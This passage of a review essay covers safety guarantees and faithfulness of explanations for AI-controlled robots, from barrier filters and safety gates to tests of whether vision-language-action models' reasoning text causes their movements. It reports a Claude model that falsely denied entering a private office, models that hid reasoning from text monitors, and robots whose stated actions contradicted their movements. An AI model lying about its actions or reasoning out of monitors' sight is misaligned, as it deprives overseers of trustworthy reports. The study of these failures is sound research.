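If the robot starts at 1.5 metres, the spare distance falls from 1.0 metre to 0.37 after one second, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and a robot that approaches more slowly has a larger spare distance. This holds whatever the policy proposes, so the engineers can prove it without examining the policy's weights.

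The proof assumes that the robot can always obey the rule. At 1.5 metres, obeying it exactly means braking at 1 metre per second squared, so the wheels must be able to brake that hard without tipping the robot over. The nurse may also move. If she walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second when it is 0.7 metres away, the rule allows the gap to close at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.8 metres per second. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, the guarantee no longer holds.

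This limit is intelligible even though the policy is not. A nurse can learn in a minute that the robot slows down as it gets nearer to her and never drives closer than half a metre. When the filter intervenes, the robot can also give her a faithful explanation, such as "I slowed down because you were 0.7 metres away." But the filter doesn't help her understand why the robot turned round in the corridor, because turning round broke no limit and the filter didn't intervene.

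Engineers can prove that the robot will keep its distance because, to use London's comparison, they understand braking about as well as they understand bridges. They have to rely on trials for its choice of where to go, which they understand only about as well as doctors understand lithium.

### Average and worst-case performance

Robot makers describe the same division as one between average and worst-case performance. Daniele Pucci, who heads an Italian humanoid maker, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that a machine can be "clever on average" without being "safe in the worst case". His company's robot has a skin that senses contact and nearby objects, and safety controls that are independent of the AI.

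Rachman and colleagues show why averages are not enough. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. Reducing that to one mistake a day would require a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a maker would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. A proven limit on the robot's behaviour covers all 10,000 movements on its first day, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

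Worst-case safety is harder to guarantee for the newest robots than for older ones. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, points out that existing safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings. Even cutting the power, the simplest fallback, can be dangerous with a humanoid, which needs active control to stay upright and could fall on someone nearby. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, adds that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake earlier in its decision-making. Collision avoidance may prevent the injury, but the robot will keep making the mistake until someone finds it.

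### Hazards that depend on meaning

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, reports that most research on humanoid safety concerns physical dangers such as collisions and falls. But many hazards depend on what things are and what people mean. Rachman and colleagues open their essay with the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." A robot that took this too literally could scald a frail resident without coming too close, moving too fast or pushing too hard.

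In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots recognise hazards like this. They used general-purpose models, which can also write text and code, to control a robot arm directly. Some instructions were dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others were harmless until something in the scene made them dangerous, such as a laptop in the path of a full cup or a cat that jumped into the laundry basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. In a third group, the robot had to remember something, such as an allergy the user had mentioned earlier. They counted near misses as harm, including carrying a knife over someone's hand.

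They also tested a remedy. A second neural network takes the camera images and a written safety policy and outputs a score between 0 and 1 before the robot starts a task, before each action, and before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. If the score is too low, the software blocks the step. The robot's own model gets the same policy. The table shows how often harm occurred with and without these checks. The simulated results come from 92 tasks, each run three times, and the real ones from 13 tasks, each run once.

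| Model controlling the arm | Simulated, no gates | Simulated, with gates | Real arm, no gates | Real arm, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
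| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without the gates, the models made mistakes that would matter in a care home. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy, and in one simulated run, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup for someone who could take only one. Some of the harm occurred simply because GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 often moved the arm erratically.

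The gates clearly help, but 13 runs without harm show only, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below about 21%. GPT-6 Astra's harm-free record in simulation is stronger evidence. If repeated runs of a task tend to turn out the same way, that record amounts to about 92 independent trials, which puts the limit at about 3%. Even this figure applies only to situations like the ones the researchers thought of. With the gates, four of the five models tested on the real arm handled 11 of the 13 tasks safely and correctly. They failed at moving a cleaver around a person's hand and at handing someone a small knife, and a care-home robot would have to hand things to people all day. In these two tasks the models harmed nobody, but they either refused to act or never finished. In simulation, the two GPT models rarely declined such tasks.

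Two other recent tests suggest that good behaviour in conversation doesn't carry over to robots. In September 2026, the research group Robocurve had three neural policies control real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five dangerous actions. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that these included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task, and concludes that the machine itself needs limits.

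In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations. When the researchers described a situation in text, the models nearly always behaved well. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand what was around them, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this figure does not predict how often it would happen in a home. But the results show that a maker can't use a model's record in conversation as evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot.

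### What filters and test records miss

Zhu and colleagues note that control barrier functions address only hazards that someone can specify in advance as limits on measurable quantities. For example, a maker who foresees that bathwater could scald someone can fit a valve that limits its temperature. But a phone and a bowl of water are both harmless until the robot brings them together, and a building with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs of them, too many for anyone to write a limit for each.

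The gates in Zhu and colleagues' study cover such cases because a neural network does the judging, so they are not the simple, checkable components that made the filter attractive. Nobody can tell from the network why it scored a step as safe. For the two strongest GPT models, more than 99.9% of the actions the gates approved were safe. But if a task needs ten approvals, up to 1% of tasks could still include an unsafe action. The gates also don't monitor the robot during a long movement, except when it opens its gripper or pours.

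Even the barrier rule depends on sensing. If the sensor overestimates distances by 0.2 metres, the filter will stop the robot 0.3 metres from the nurse instead of 0.5. Engineers can allow for a known error by raising the limit to 0.7 metres. A larger limit doesn't help if a neural network detects people in the camera image and misses a resident half hidden by a door, because the filter then has no distance to check against the limit. A laser scanner can measure distance without a neural network, but it can't reliably tell a resident from a laundry trolley, so the robot would have to keep half a metre away from everything and would not fit through most doors.

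Some tasks require an exception to the limit. To hand over a glass, the robot has to come closer than half a metre, so some part of the system must detect the handover and switch to a rule that keeps speed and force low. If that part is a neural network, the proof holds only when the network is right.

A robot can also stay within every limit by doing very little. Zhu and colleagues tested the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, on a smaller set of simulated tasks. It caused no harm in 39 runs but achieved a safe and correct result in only 28% of them. A safety guarantee therefore has to come with a figure for how often the robot does its job.

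That figure comes from trials, which are weak evidence about situations they didn't include. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medical AI a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work on new cases. London would restrict each system to the uses it was tested for. This is easier with a diagnostic program that receives one kind of scan than with a robot in a corridor, where new objects may appear every day.

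### Whether explanations would do better

Defenders of this view reply that explanations have the same gaps. Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes can report only quantities that someone thought to label, just as a filter enforces only limits that someone thought to write down. Most rule-based agents depend on neural perception, as many filters do. An explanation of one turn, like a record of past rounds, does not show what the robot will do in a new place.

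An explanation also leaves the opaque network making the decisions, a point that Babic and colleagues make about medical AI, as HealthExec reports. The robot's own account may also be false. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had. A barrier at the office door would have kept the robot out, whatever it said afterwards.

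This reply is right that explanations can't replace limits, but it underrates what they can add. An explanation can sometimes reveal a hazard that is missing from a filter's list. When Sagar and colleagues found that their small robot was avoiding darkness rather than the colour orange, they learned that it might drive into a pale obstacle, and anyone could then have tested for that. An explanation can do this without being complete. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve people's working understanding of a black box and the accuracy of doctors who use one.

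An operator can also learn about her particular situation from an explanation, while a test record averages over many situations. If the care-home robot completes 95% of its drinks rounds, that is a good reason to use it. But if it turns back at every wet-floor sign, it has almost no chance of reaching room 12 on a second attempt while the sign is still there. London's approach could deal with this by testing the robot in corridors with signs and adding a warning to its instructions, without anyone explaining the network. However, someone would first have to suspect the sign, and the test that confirmed the engineers' suspicion also explained why the robot turned back.

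## Do the explanations match what moves the robot?

Zawalski and colleagues' robot arm performed better when it wrote out its reasoning before moving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that such an improvement doesn't show that the written reasons were the real ones. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful. For instance, practice at describing scenes might make a network better at noticing obstacles, even if its movements then depended on the image and not on the description.

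### What a causal test requires

Foutter and colleagues study self-driving cars, whose neural policies take in camera images and output a short path. Before it drives, their car describes the scene, justifies what it is about to do and chooses a brief command such as "keep lane" or "turn right". In a perfectly faithful car, each stage would depend only on the one before it:

image → description → justification → command → path

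To test whether an explanation matches what moves the robot, an engineer changes one stage of its reasoning and checks whether the later stages follow. If the engineer replaces the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, even though the image still favours staying in the lane. If the car stays in the lane, its path must have come from the image without depending on that decision.

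This test is impractical to build into training, so researchers often check only whether the text and the movement agree, as the checker in *Do What You Say* did. Every faithful policy passes that check, but an unfaithful one can too. Suppose two care-home robots both write "the corridor is blocked, so I will go back" and turn round whenever they see a yellow sign. In the first robot, the image causes the sentence, which then causes the turn. In the second, the image causes the sentence and the turn separately. Nobody could tell them apart by reading their text and watching them move. But if an engineer replaced the sentence with "the corridor is clear", the first robot would carry on and the second would still turn back.

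The ideal chain is too strict for most robots because they also need the image to guide their movements. A more reasonable requirement is that the text determines the choices it describes, such as whether to go on or turn back, while the image supplies the details.

Even then, the test does not fully answer the nurse's question. If the second robot had written "I am turning back because of the yellow sign", that would have been true, even though the sentence had no effect on its wheels. Conversely, the sight of the sign might cause a robot to write "the resident is asleep, so I will go back", and that sentence might then cause the turn, but the reason it gives would be false. Foutter and colleagues guard against this by also requiring the description to fit the image. Engineers therefore need to change the robot's surroundings as well as its text to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

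### How often text and movement agree

Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia that reasons in text. One version had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the other had received further training by trial and reward. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers compared these judgements with how close each version's path came to an expert driver's.

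If better reasoning had caused the better driving, the rewarded version should have improved mainly where its reasoning had improved. Its sideways position on the road did improve most reliably in those scenes. But it also improved where neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and in some scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the link weak and inconclusive, and 200 scenes split into several groups can't support a stronger conclusion.

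They then tried training a car to be consistent. A second network, a critic called Pinocchio, checked five links in each run: whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the command fits the justification, and the path fits both the command and the justification. The car earned a reward for each consistent link and for an accurate path. The table gives the results for about 20,000 German driving scenes that were not in the training data.

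| Training | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| With a reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| With a reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| With the critic's reward | 61.4% | 71.1% |

With the critic, the model was more than twice as consistent as the original, and its path error was only about 4% larger than when it was rewarded for accuracy alone. The best car's path still did not fit its justification in 29% of cases. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results. The car may partly have learned to write explanations that Gemini rates highly. However, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

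A harder test used 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to include a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The car trained with the critic planned a suitable path in 31.8% of these scenes, but its reasoning responded suitably to the hazard in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the path was suitable but the reasoning was not. One of the other cars wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but then sped up.

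The car trained with the critic got both right, and connected them, in 7.6% of the 66 scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for the best of the other models. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. None of the models had seen AI-edited images in training, which may partly explain the low scores.

### Changing the text

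Even very high agreement between a robot's written reasoning and its path cannot rule out that something other than the reasoning produced the movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the text. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten movements. Their ten simulated tasks all take place in the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image alone which task to do.

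To make a text wrong, the researchers replaced each object's name with that of another object, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They changed the instruction, the reasoning text, both or neither, and ran 600 rollouts for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong, because the robot wrote it from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
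| Wrong | Right, because the researchers inserted it | 59.3% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison because the instruction is equally wrong in both. Inserting the right reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains of 10 to 87 points on all ten tasks. If the reasoning had only repeated what the image already determined, replacing it would have made no difference. The text therefore influences this robot's movements, so anyone able to tamper with it could misdirect the robot.

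However, the correct reasoning only partly offset the wrong instruction. Success was still 38.0 points below the normal rate. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The instruction probably also affects the movements without going through the reasoning. Some of the gap may instead come from the conflict between the two texts, or from the way the researchers inserted the reasoning, which differed slightly from how the model normally generates it.

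Trinh and colleagues suggest three easy controls that would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to give the robot the wrong instruction with no reasoning, which would show how much of the recovery came from removing the wrong text and how much from supplying the right text. The second is to count how often the robot carries out the wrong task, since a robot that tries the right task and fails could just be confused. The third is to reinsert the robot's own text, unchanged, throughout whole rollouts.

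The effect also varies by task and model. In an earlier run with the right instruction, wrong reasoning lowered success by 19 points on these ten tasks but by only 3 to 6 points on three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more about what the robot has to do. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which another VLA, GraspVLA, received instructions that did not match its reasoning. It carried out the task in its reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction.

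### Correcting the text

Outside a laboratory, an operator would more often want to correct a robot's mistaken reasoning. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a tool that corrects the reasoning automatically as the robot writes it. A separate network uses the camera images and the unfinished text to estimate how likely the finished text is to be correct. When the estimate is too low, the tool makes promising next words more likely and unpromising ones less likely. The tool doesn't change the robot's own network, so any difference in behaviour must come from the text.

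For the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, the share of reasoning that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 hard simulated scenes, where the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the reference path, collisions fell by 30.4%, from 46 to 32. The model produced more than twice as many statements about braking as before, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. Over all 888 scenes, collisions fell by only 5.6%, which was not statistically significant.

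This is good evidence that the text helps control the car, but it does not show that any particular sentence gives the reason for a particular movement. Foutter and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5 with painted hazards, and its reasoning and path both responded properly in under 5% of those scenes. In one, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

Karnik and colleagues also tried the tool on DeepThinkVLA, the model in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. The model's statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and those about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. However, the robot's success rate in 1,509 simulated rollouts was 78.86% before and 78.26% after. The new text changed the outcome of 145 rollouts, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

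To see why, Karnik and colleagues compared what the robot wrote about its gripper with what its fingers did next. Without the tool, the fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the robot can sensibly write "grasp the cup" for several chunks before its fingers close. The contradictions are more worrying. When the robot wrote that it would release an object, its gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened. An operator who read "release the glass" and reached for it would often find the robot gripping it more tightly.

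In a further test, Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning in 100 rollouts. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the stated actions, so that "grasp" became "release". With so few rollouts, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. Replacing the text did change the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of the chunks, but not in the direction the new text implied.

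The two seemingly conflicting sets of results for DeepThinkVLA are consistent if the robot relies on its reasoning mainly for information it can't get elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues gave the robot a wrong instruction in a scene that allowed ten different tasks, so the inserted reasoning was its only source for the right task. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, and the robot had a clear view of the objects, so it apparently didn't need its reasoning.

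This is a problem for the nurse, because a robot on an ordinary drinks round has a correct instruction and a camera image of the corridor. In those conditions, its text is least likely to have influenced what it did, and she could not tell this by reading it.

### Replaying a robot's activations

Engineers can also look for explanations in a robot's activations. Häon, Buurmeijer, Swann and their colleagues did this and showed that changing certain activations changes the robot's movement. But a feature that is active whenever a robot reaches for a cup might represent either the cup or the place where the cup stood during training. If the two went together in the demonstrations, engineers can't tell by adjusting the feature which one it represents.

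Grant, Zhao and Wang, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, try to separate them with a method called activation injection:

1. They record a robot's activations while it carries out one task.
2. They start the robot on a different task in a different scene.
3. At every step, they overwrite the activations in certain layers with the recorded ones.
4. They compare the resulting movements with those of both tasks.

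If the recorded activations meant "pick up the soup", the robot should head for the soup wherever it now is. If they meant "go to this place", it should repeat its old path, even if nothing is there.

With π0.5, the movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts. With SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, this happened only slightly more than half the time (52.1% and 57.0%). In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% when the researchers injected the activations into the part that generates movements, and 25.6% when they injected them into the part that handles language and images.

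These rates also depend on how the researchers calculate them. The researchers exclude steps where the movement resembles both tasks about equally, which make up 0.3% of the steps for π0.5 but 60% for a model called X-VLA. For GR00T N1.5, the rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% if they compare the speed and direction of the robot's hand instead of the commands it receives. The near-perfect figure for π0.5 is therefore weak evidence about VLAs in general.

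Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. They recorded the model's activations while the arm stacked blocks, then told it to put a soft toy in a bowl and injected the recorded activations. The arm went to the blocks in all 26 trials. When they reversed the tasks, it switched to the recorded task in 18 of 26 trials. It never switched without an injection, and it switched only once in 48 trials when they injected random activations of the same size.

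They then moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the injection, the arm grasped once and then released at the recorded place in all 50 trials. If another block was where the arm grasped, it picked up that block. Otherwise, it closed its gripper on air.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these robots run motor programs tied to fixed positions. They think this explains why many VLAs fail when someone moves an object slightly. In their opening example, a robot puts a tin of soup in a basket as instructed, but when the basket is five centimetres further to the left, it puts the soup on the floor.

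The conclusion goes somewhat further than the injection experiment supports. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote two of the last layers of an 18-layer action expert, at every position in the chunk and at every step. That left very little of the network to respond to the new scene, so a high replay rate is partly to be expected. In the trials on the real arm, they also reused the noise from the recorded run. Most importantly, the same arm went to the object's new position when nothing was injected, so in normal operation π0.5 can evidently work out a new destination from what it sees, at least over this distance.

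The experiment does show that, in the last layers, the information specifies a place and no longer tracks an object. An engineer would therefore be wrong to label one of those activations "reaching for the glass". If a resident's bedside table had moved, a nurse who relied on that label would expect the robot to find the glass, when the activation only meant that the arm was heading for a certain point in space.

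Grant and colleagues also found that a robot can register an instruction without obeying it. Late-layer activations clearly reflected what kind of instruction the robot had received, but when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. An earlier abstract of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* described language as "read but not used". The full study limits this claim to situations where the robot can tell from the scene what to do. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time on tasks with clear visual cues, but only 5.8% where one scene allowed several goals. The same pattern appeared when researchers changed DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text.

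### When several methods agree

Most tools for reading activations come from research on language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven properties of language models that these tools rely on, including a single pass through the network for each output and a target word that researchers can check. Depending on its design, a VLA lacks between two and six of them. The tools still produce plausible numbers for a VLA, but the numbers no longer mean what they meant for a language model. Buurmeijer and colleagues also say that findings about language models do not carry over to VLAs in any simple way.

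For example, researchers who examine only one of the ten passes by Rho's action expert might mistake a feature of that pass for the reason behind the whole movement.

Grant and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can score well and still lose information the robot needs. They replaced some of π0.5's activations with such a reconstruction, averaged over all the movements in a chunk. The reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation, which is excellent by the usual measure, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

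In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), the philosophers Schuster and Boge propose two requirements for judging explanations of a neural network, since there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. First, each method should give consistent explanations when researchers apply it to closely related cases. Second, different methods should give the same explanation in comparable situations, which they call explanatory robustness.

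The nurse's heat map could fail either requirement. Suppose the engineers make heat maps for ten nearly identical images of the corridor, and the robot makes the same turn for each. If the glowing patch is on the sign in six maps and on the door in four, the method is not consistent with itself, and the engineers shouldn't trust any single map. If the patch stays on the sign, they can compare the result with those of other methods, such as masking parts of the image or testing the concept "yellow" with BaTCAVe.

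Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have less in common. Two kinds of heat map, for example, may share an assumption and make the same mistake. Schuster and Boge accept that all available methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so they want each one validated separately first. But a method can also be consistently wrong, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Their two requirements are useful for rejecting bad explanations, but meeting both doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

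Researchers can check explanations better for robots than for many other AI systems, because they can remove the sign and send the robot down the corridor again. This shows whether the sign made a difference, which even perfect agreement between heat maps cannot show.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some robots reason in a form that nobody can read. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, consider text a poor medium for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many action chunks and helps little with the next one, and words convey exact positions and forces poorly. Their model instead produces a series of vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, and generates movements from them without ever translating them into words.

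These thoughts are meant to be verifiable by another copy of the model, not by a person. During training, a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, predicts the robot's movements from the image and a compressed form of the thoughts. If its predictions are wrong, training changes the thoughts that the first network produces.

On a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, the average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The improvement was largest where objects had moved or the goal had changed. On two real robots, the share of subtasks completed was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5.

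Wu, Matsushima and Ota also designed the model so that local movements can't bypass the thoughts. Its vectors may therefore influence the robot's actions more than DeepThinkVLA's sentences do. If so, they would be closer to the real cause of the movement but useless to the nurse, who can't read them. Trinh and colleagues note that other robots reason in predicted images of what should happen next. A person can look at those, but a picture of the robot back at the nurses' station wouldn't tell the nurse why it went there.

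Even a model that writes text may do part of its reasoning outside that text. Trinh and colleagues cite research which found that if a language model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the text. The text is therefore most reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem, which is becoming less common among the strongest language models.

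The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those earlier models could solve this way. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without text (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

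Both studies concern language models, but VLAs build on such models and may inherit the ability. DeepThinkVLA's results with gibberish also suggest that picking up a cup needs less written reasoning than solving a mathematics problem.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way of training language models to put as much information as possible about their final output into their reasoning text. On three safety benchmarks, this made the models' behaviour easier to predict from that text. A robot trained this way might write text that tells a nurse what it is about to do, but text can predict an action well without containing the reason for it.

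### A test that would settle the question

To find out whether a robot's explanations are faithful, engineers would have to start with explanations that nobody has edited and test the claims in them. Suppose the care-home robot writes, "I am turning back because of the yellow sign." The engineers could rerun the same moment with one change at a time, using the same noise:

- They erase the sign from the images, as they did to trace the original turn. If the explanation is faithful, the robot goes on to room 12 and no longer mentions a sign.
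- They restore the sign and erase other things nearby, such as the shiny strip of floor and the edge of the door. The robot should still turn back.
- They leave the images alone and replace the text with "the corridor is clear". If the robot goes on, the text helped to cause the turn. If it turns back anyway, the text may still be true, but only as a description.
- They reinsert the original text unchanged. If this alone alters the movement, the method of inserting text is interfering with the result.

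As before, they would repeat all of this with other draws of noise.

These edits test only causes that someone has thought of, so the engineers should also try the explanation method on a robot whose reasons they largely know in advance. They could train one on demonstrations in which people always turn back at a yellow sign, while the lighting, floor, doors and time of day vary at random. They would need to confirm with edited images that the robot had learned to respond to the sign and not, say, to its shadow. Colleagues who had not seen the demonstrations would then try to work out from the robot's text, heat maps or activations why it turns back. If they couldn't identify the sign as the cause, nobody should rely on the method in a real care home.

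The studies so far have used most of the methods needed to check a robot's unedited explanations one by one, but none has combined them for that purpose. Foutter and colleagues edited the scene, Trinh and Karnik and their colleagues replaced the text, and Grant and colleagues replaced activations.

The number of explanations tested also matters. If a maker tested 100 and found four unfaithful, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence, which is above the 5% that the care home's guarantee allowed.

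## Can a guarantee be proved for a neural network?

Testing more explanations would lower the highest plausible rate of unfaithful ones, but never to zero, so a full guarantee would need a proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no guarantee is possible for the most capable systems, because some of their decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and understandable. Other researchers have proved that explanations for individual decisions of small networks are correct.

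### Yampolskiy's argument

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) is mainly about superintelligent AI acting in new and unrestricted settings. Yampolskiy grants that people can understand simple systems in restricted settings, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. A care-home robot falls between these cases, so each step of his argument needs checking separately.

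He starts with a dilemma about explaining a network's decision, which can depend on billions of weights. An explanation that reports every weight is a copy of the network, which nobody can follow, and one that leaves some out is inaccurate. His example is a lender's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation of a refusal that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that also contributed, and the decision could have been different if the network had used only those two facts.

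An explanation of a network's decision can be accurate without mentioning every number in the calculation. Suppose a network takes in a hundred facts about each person and refuses everyone whose income is below a certain amount, whatever the other 99 facts are. "Your income is below that amount" would then be a short and completely accurate explanation of a refusal, even though the calculation used all hundred facts. Whether a decision has such a short explanation depends on the particular network.

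Another step relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this matching may not preserve what the decisions are about.

The step doesn't work for the nurse's question, which was what made the robot turn round. An answer such as "With these images and this noise, the network outputs a turn" is a statement about a finite calculation, and anyone can prove it by repeating the calculation. Gödel's theorem could matter only for a proof that a decision was correct, which is Yampolskiy's idea of a perfect explanation but not what the nurse asked for. For instance, a chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces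 checkmate in 12 moves.

Yampolskiy's point about human limits is harder to dismiss. He notes that people could read a network rewritten as a huge tree of "if" statements but could not understand it, and the simulated running robot, whose decision tree had 4,879 leaves, supports him. However, this is a problem only when the reasons are long, since anyone can remember a short one such as a yellow sign.

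In his remaining step, Yampolskiy treats explanation as compression. Engineers could write any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as one very long number. A useful explanation would be a shorter version that keeps everything relevant. But no method can shorten every number without losing information, because there are fewer short numbers than long ones. An AI could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best. A care home might still accept such an AI, and its decisions may be only slightly worse, judging by how well some robots perform when run by readable code.

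### Counting rules and descriptions

A small example shows the strength of the compression argument. Suppose a robot considers ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person is near and whether the floor is wet. These facts can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. A rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each combination, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

Now consider every description of at most 100 bits, which is about 12 typed characters. Their number is

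1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 = 2^101 − 1

Each description can specify at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in 10^277 has an exact description this short. Even with 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence of 125 characters, fewer than one rule in eight million has an exact description. This is true in any language, provided people choose the language before they see the rule.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, develops this idea into a general theory. Rao measures a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and treats an explanation as a simpler rule that imitates the original. One of the theorems is that for almost every rule, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

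That claim is too strong. In the example, a description could list the first 614 answers and guess "go" for the other 410. It would need little more than 60% of the space and be right about 80% of the time. But Rao's method of proof does work for much shorter descriptions. Fewer than one rule in 10^25 has a 100-bit description that is right in at least three-quarters of the situations.

These figures apply to rules picked at random, where the answer in one situation is unrelated to the answer in a similar one. Training doesn't pick rules at random. A rule such as "Stop if a person is near" covers all 1,024 situations in a few words, and Rao points out that a simple rule always has an equally simple exact explanation.

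Any network that fits in a computer is also very far from a random rule. At 16 bits each, Rho's 5.2 billion parameters take up about 84 billion bits, while a list of stop-or-go answers for every possible 224-by-224-pixel colour image would take up 2^1,204,224 bits. But 84 billion bits is still far more than a person could read. Nobody knows how much shorter an exact description of Rho could be, and no general method can calculate the length of the shortest one. The counting argument therefore shows that some conceivable rules have no short explanation, but it does not show whether the rules that robots learn have one.

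Rao's central theorem applies to every model, not just random ones. It shows that an explanation substantially simpler than the model must give a different answer for at least one input, which is a mathematical form of Rudin's point about imitations. The theorem does not show how many answers differ or which ones, so the only difference might be for an image that a camera could never record in a real corridor.

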